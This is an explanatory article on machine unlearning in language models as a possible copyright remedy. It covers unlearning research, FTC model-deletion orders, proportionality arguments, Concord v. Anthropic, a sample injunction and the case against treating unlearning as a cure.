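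After unlearning, no answers contained exact copying, compared with nearly all of them before. Another language model scored how similar the outputs were to the original passages, from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the scores for style, plot and character were close to 1. Afterward, style averaged about 0.25 to 0.35, and plot, character and setting averaged about 0.15 to 0.35. The English version had scored about 0.2 before it was trained on the passages, so unlearning removed most of the similarity that training had added. The Dutch version had started below 0.1, so more of the added similarity remained.

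Some individual outputs were still very similar to the originals, especially in their characters and fictional worlds. The researchers caution that legal experts have yet to confirm how these scores relate to infringement. The researchers also used European law as their standard, and American copyright does not protect style by itself.

### Does the material stay out?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned material tends to return after further training, even on harmless text, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the same for biology knowledge. Developers keep updating their models, so this can happen even if nobody is trying to undo the unlearning. The latter paper also notes that a developer that controls the weights can apply the same correction after each update with little compute.

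Methods that make forgetting last longer may also make it harder for a model to learn new tasks. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes experiments in which some models that resisted relearning the forgotten material were also substantially worse at such learning.

### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. They would reserve it for methods that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They want other names for training a model to refuse questions, replacing its answers or filtering its outputs, though these methods may be useful.

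Their main concern is that many tests give a perfect score to a model that refuses every question about a book, even though a retrained model would answer some of them from other sources. By their standard, SAUL's score of zero suggests that it differs from the retrained model, not that it unlearned better. A properly unlearned model could still quote a passage from a disputed work if that passage also appeared in text the developer was allowed to use. But it would have to lose any general skill it had gained only from the disputed works.

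Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs, so their proposal is mostly about terminology. The terminology matters in court because an expert who says that a model has "unlearned" an article could mean that the model matches one retrained without the article, or merely that it no longer recites the article when asked.

### What could a developer prove?

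A developer that retrains from scratch can use its records to prove that it left out the listed files, but it cannot easily prove that no copies or quotations remained elsewhere in the data. Retraining also would not settle whether a plaintiff's work caused a particular output. If the new model produces something similar, other copies of the work may be responsible. If it doesn't, the difference may be due to chance, since two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

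With approximate unlearning, the developer can prove how the model performed on specified tests. Suppose it tests 3,000 works chosen at random from the plaintiffs' list and can extract none of them. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the works on the list are extractable by that test. On a list of 10.8 million works, that is up to about 10,800 extractable works. To lower the limit to 100, the developer would have to test about 324,000 works and extract none.

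Such results apply only to the prompts and thresholds the developer used. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress that a claim is unsupported if the test for it is missing. They also note that a search index, cache or stored conversation can bring deleted material back into a system after the developer has changed the model.

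Without a retrained model for comparison, the developer cannot directly show that its altered model behaves like one that was never trained on the works. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining experiment or a version of the model saved before training on the disputed data began. A saved version would not help if the works were in the training data from the start.

A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than any set of tests, but Xu, Ni and colleagues report that no earlier method offers one for language models with 7 billion or more parameters. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their own method limits what some detectors can infer from the model's confidence in a text. The proof would help show that the text left little of one kind of trace in the model, but it would not establish that the model cannot produce something substantially similar to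 the text.

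## Would a court accept unlearning in place of destruction?

The American precedents for deleting a trained model come mainly from privacy enforcement. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete personal information taken from Facebook users. Within ten days the company also had to destroy any "algorithms or equations" that originated from the information "in whole or in part". In 2021 the FTC issued a similar order against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained a face recognition model on its users' pictures. According to Wilf-Townsend, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over this training and about whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts.

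These orders would carry little weight in a copyright suit, because neither company fought its order in court. Everalbum settled. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, though its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app developer Aleksandr Kogan settled. Wilf-Townsend notes that the FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases, so there is very little case law on the limits of its powers.

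The FTC also faces an easier test than a publisher does, because it doesn't have to meet *eBay*'s requirement that private plaintiffs prove an injury money cannot repair. It has mostly targeted specialized tools that seem to have owed much of their value to the unlawful data, unlike a general language model. It has also sometimes asked for less than full deletion. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused any deletion that was "technically infeasible". In a case about children's voice recordings, it let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred the company from using deleted recordings in future ones.

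### How much did the data contribute?

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly that the FTC's wording ignores how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI could lose its main models over a single 500-word blog post. Even the complete works of Shakespeare would make up only about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. FTC officials defend deletion as a form of disgorgement, but disgorgement requires wrongdoers to give up only the profits attributable to the wrong. Without that limit, anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's existence and demand a large settlement.

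Under the article's proposal, a judge would first roughly estimate the model's value and the share of it that comes from the unlawful data. If most of the value comes from that data, deletion is probably proportionate. The parties could still save the model by bargaining, because a plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell the right to enforce it. If the share is small, the judge should consider how culpable the defendant was, compare the hardship to each side and to third parties, and ask whether a milder order would work.

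For the comparison of hardships, Wilf-Townsend draws on cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbor's land. If the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the trespass, courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay for the strip of land. A model developer could make the same argument if it had no reason to doubt the data, the data added little value, retraining would be very expensive and the model would do the plaintiff little further harm. But courts start out favoring removal because the builder has broken the law. They sometimes order the owner to alter the building instead of demolishing it.

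Unlearning resembles an order to alter, rather than demolish, a building that crosses a property boundary. The difference is that nobody can show exactly where a newspaper article is stored in a model's weights, as a surveyor can for a wall that crosses the boundary.

The proportionality test also has the awkward result of favoring a developer that copies from everyone over one that copies from a single source, because only the first can tell each plaintiff that its share is tiny. Wilf-Townsend recognizes that many small harms may add up to a strong case, and suggests that group lawsuits are the best way to bring them to court.

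### An invented example

Suppose a developer spent $200 million training a language model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 5 billion came from one news publisher. The figures in this example are invented, and training cost is a proxy for the model's value. The publisher supplied 0.05% of the tokens, which corresponds to $100,000 of the cost. If its articles were 20 times as valuable per token as average text, they would account for $2 million, or 1%.

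| Test | Facts of the invented case | What they favor |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Deletion destroys $200 million of value to remove $2 million | Keeping the model |
| Culpability | A data vendor assured the developer that it had the rights | Keeping the model |
| Hardship | The model costs the publisher $1 million a year in lost sales | Keeping the model, with some relief |
| Alternatives | Unlearning costs $4 million and prevents 95% of the loss | Unlearning |

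A judge could order unlearning and make the developer pay for the remaining loss of $50,000 a year. But the developer might reply that it would rather pay the full $1 million a year, since unlearning would take more than four years to pay for itself. The publisher would then have to show that money would not adequately compensate it.

Different facts can reverse the result. If the developer had evaded the publisher's paywall after failing to get a license, its culpability might justify deletion despite the disproportion. If the articles made up 60% of the value of a specialized news tool, deletion would pass the first test.

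### Alternatives to deletion

A court should grant no broader relief than the harm requires, so Wilf-Townsend wants judges to compare deletion with less burdensome orders. Further training (fine-tuning) and output filters can block the most common ways of getting a work out of a model, though a determined user may still succeed. Wilf-Townsend also lists unlearning as an alternative, despite its technical flaws. With any of these methods, judges would have to tolerate some failures and choose between competing experts. Wilf-Townsend therefore accepts that deletion, which is simpler to supervise, may occasionally be the better order.

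A court could also impose a license under which the developer pays a fee each time the model produces something close enough to the plaintiff's work. The judge would not have to specify any technology, and the developer would have a financial reason to use whatever method reduced copying most cheaply, whether that was unlearning or something else. A fee above the market price would strengthen that incentive.

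The fee would be difficult to apply because a court would have to decide whether text that is 80% or 90% identical triggers it, and someone would have to detect that text. A license also forces the owner to sell, which a publisher that wants to keep its work out of chatbots would regard as a defeat.

### Concord v. Anthropic

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over lyrics from at least 500 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending. To settle the part of the request about Claude's outputs, Anthropic agreed on 30 December 2024 to what the law firm Pillsbury calls a partial injunction, concerning the guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. The agreement covers the suppression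 of outputs and does not address what the model's weights contain.

On 25 March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused the rest of the request, which would have stopped Anthropic from using the publishers' lyrics to train future models. She called its scope "elusive and poorly defined", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The publishers could not say how many songs it covered, and Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025) reports that it might also have included works they hadn't shown they owned.

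The publishers also had not proved irreparable harm, according to the lawyer Su Li's account of the order in Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. Judge Lee thought the alleged damage to their reputation came largely from Claude's outputs, which the parties had already dealt with. She found too little support for their claim that training reduced their license fees from lyrics websites, and noted that those sites do not compete with Claude. Even if the publishers had proved this loss, they had not shown that money could not compensate for it.

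Li concludes that the obstacle to such injunctions is a lack of legal clarity, not technical feasibility. The case supports the point about legal clarity but not the one about feasibility. The publishers had told the judge that they were not asking Anthropic to retrain its models or extract data from them, so she never had to decide whether unlearning was feasible. She also left fair use and infringement for later, so the ruling is a limited guide to a final order.

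The next day she dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, but allowed the publishers to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. She later let the amended claims proceed, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. The publishers had argued that the guardrails showed Anthropic knew users were obtaining lyrics, since the company knew every time someone triggered them. A developer that offers a filter as a remedy may therefore produce evidence that the plaintiff can use against it.

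In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, in training and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use. She heard the motion on 21 October and had not ruled by 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

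On 4 November she dismissed claims in the publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The training claim probably survives. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains that Anthropic had moved to dismiss only the claims about outputs and copyright management information.

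If the publishers win the first suit, they can give the judge a fixed list of 499 songs, which they failed to do when they sought the preliminary injunction. Anthropic has said that it has no particular need for their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The publishers cite this statement against Anthropic's fair use defense. The statement would help Anthropic argue that destroying Claude over the lyrics was disproportionate, but would make it harder to call removing them a hardship.

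### What an unlearning order might look like

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do, without referring to the complaint or another document. An order to "remove the lyrics from the model" would probably fail, because even researchers disagree about what removal means. A judge could instead borrow the 0.1% threshold from the Books3 study. Here is a sample order, written for illustration:

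> Within 90 days, the defendant shall change the weights of Model X so that, given the first 50 tokens of any 100-token passage from the 499 songs printed in Appendix A, the model assigns a probability below 0.1% to the exact next 50 tokens. The defendant shall not offer Model X, or any model derived from its weights, until a court-appointed examiner confirms this result with output filters turned off.

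The order is specific enough for the defendant to check whether it has complied, because it names a model, a list of works and a number. It also lets the defendant choose the method, including retraining. But it is too strict when a song repeats itself. If the first 50 tokens contain a chorus that recurs in the next 50, a model that was never trained on the song might complete the passage. The judge could exempt any passage that a comparison model, trained without the songs, also completes.

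The order is too lenient in another way. A model that changed one word in every line would pass its test while still producing output a court might find infringing. The publishers also object to distorted lyrics and AI-written substitutes, which the test would miss.

**Verification.** A song of 400 tokens contains 301 overlapping passages of 100 tokens, so 499 songs of that length would need about 150,000 tests, and an examiner could run them all. The 10.8 million works in the Times litigation, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, would need about 9.7 billion. Those tests would process nearly a trillion tokens, about 7% of the amount OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, so the examiner would probably have to use a sample. Either way, the examiner would need access to the model's probabilities. The judge would also have to decide whether one failure in 150,000 tests puts the defendant in contempt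 or whether the order should allow a small error rate.

The defendant would pay for the unlearning and the examiner, and would bear any damage to the model's other abilities. The sample order sets no limit on that damage. If the only method that passed the test ruined the model, the order would amount to destruction, and the defendant could ask the court to change it. The 90-day deadline might also be too short for a developer that had to retrain the model.

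The order covers later models built from Model X's weights, but not a new model trained from scratch on the same lyrics. To cover such a model, the judge would have to forbid future training on the songs. The publishers asked for this in their request for a preliminary injunction, but without a list of the songs, which this order would need. Further training can also bring unlearned material back, so the examiner would have to repeat the tests after updates. The parties could also dispute whether a new model trained on Model X's outputs counts as "derived" under the order.

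**Open-weight copies.** Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the parties, their agents and employees, and others who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the model. Wilf-Townsend points out that people hold millions of copies of Meta's Llama models. In his view, a judge could refuse an order against the developer because it would do little for the plaintiff, or grant one because refusing would reward the developer for having made the harm harder to undo. Damages are the more realistic remedy for copies held by people the injunction does not bind.

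### The case against accepting unlearning

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that unlearning would not cure infringement even if it worked perfectly. For the sake of argument, they assume that the altered model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the disputed works. They also start from the premise that training without permission infringes copyright, which American courts have not settled.

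Some argue that infringement is complete as soon as the developer copies a work, just as a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft, even if the punishment may be lighter. This is correct about liability, and unlearning does not let a developer escape damages for past copying. But an injunction exists to prevent future infringement, so the judge has to consider what the model will output from now on. The comparison also helps the developer slightly, since it implies that making amends can affect the penalty.

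They next argue that the weights may remain an infringing copy, because the legal test is whether anyone can recover the work with the aid of a machine. They cite *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which an appeals court found that files of instructions for recreating protected work infringed. The argument is strong against relying on a filter, but much weaker against the perfect unlearning that Utsunomiya and colleagues assume. If the altered model responds to every prompt as the retrained one would, no prompt can extract more from it, and someone would have to recover the work by examining the weights directly. Actual methods fall well short of that ideal, so for now the argument remains strong wherever tests can still recover the work.

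The argument about the developer's head start is harder to answer. Training on good journalism or books saves a developer the cost of licensing or replacing them and helps it release a product sooner. Unlearning an article's wording does not remove those benefits. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade secrets case, *Integrated Cash Management v. Digital Transactions*, in which the court approved an injunction to cancel this kind of advantage. They worry that companies will copy first and delete only when caught if deleting the data is the worst consequence they face.

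A monetary award could address much of this. The same paper cites *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn* (1940), under which an infringer gives up the profits attributable to its infringement. The plaintiff could then claim the value of the shortcut without the court destroying the rest of the model. If the profits were impossible to estimate, or the developer had acted deliberately, a judge might go beyond unlearning and suspend the model for roughly the time the copying had saved.

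Utsunomiya and colleagues prefer that developers save versions of a model throughout training, so that they can return to one saved before they added the disputed works and resume training without them. This would remove more of the head start than unlearning does, provided the developer added the works late in training.

They contrast their view with that of Marino and others (2025), who see unlearning as a possible tool for complying with regulation despite its current problems. The two views are partly compatible, because a method that cannot excuse past copying may still help a developer obey an order about future outputs.

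Li considers unlearning more directly in Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning* and reports that it had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. Li thinks courts could adopt it if it becomes affordable and practical, and compares it to restitution, which restores things to their original state, as when a trespasser leaves the land. The comparison suits privacy cases better than copyright ones. A music publisher still has its lyrics after a developer copies them, but it wants back its licensing income and its control over further copying. Unlearning might restore some of that control, but the publisher would still have to seek the lost income as damages.
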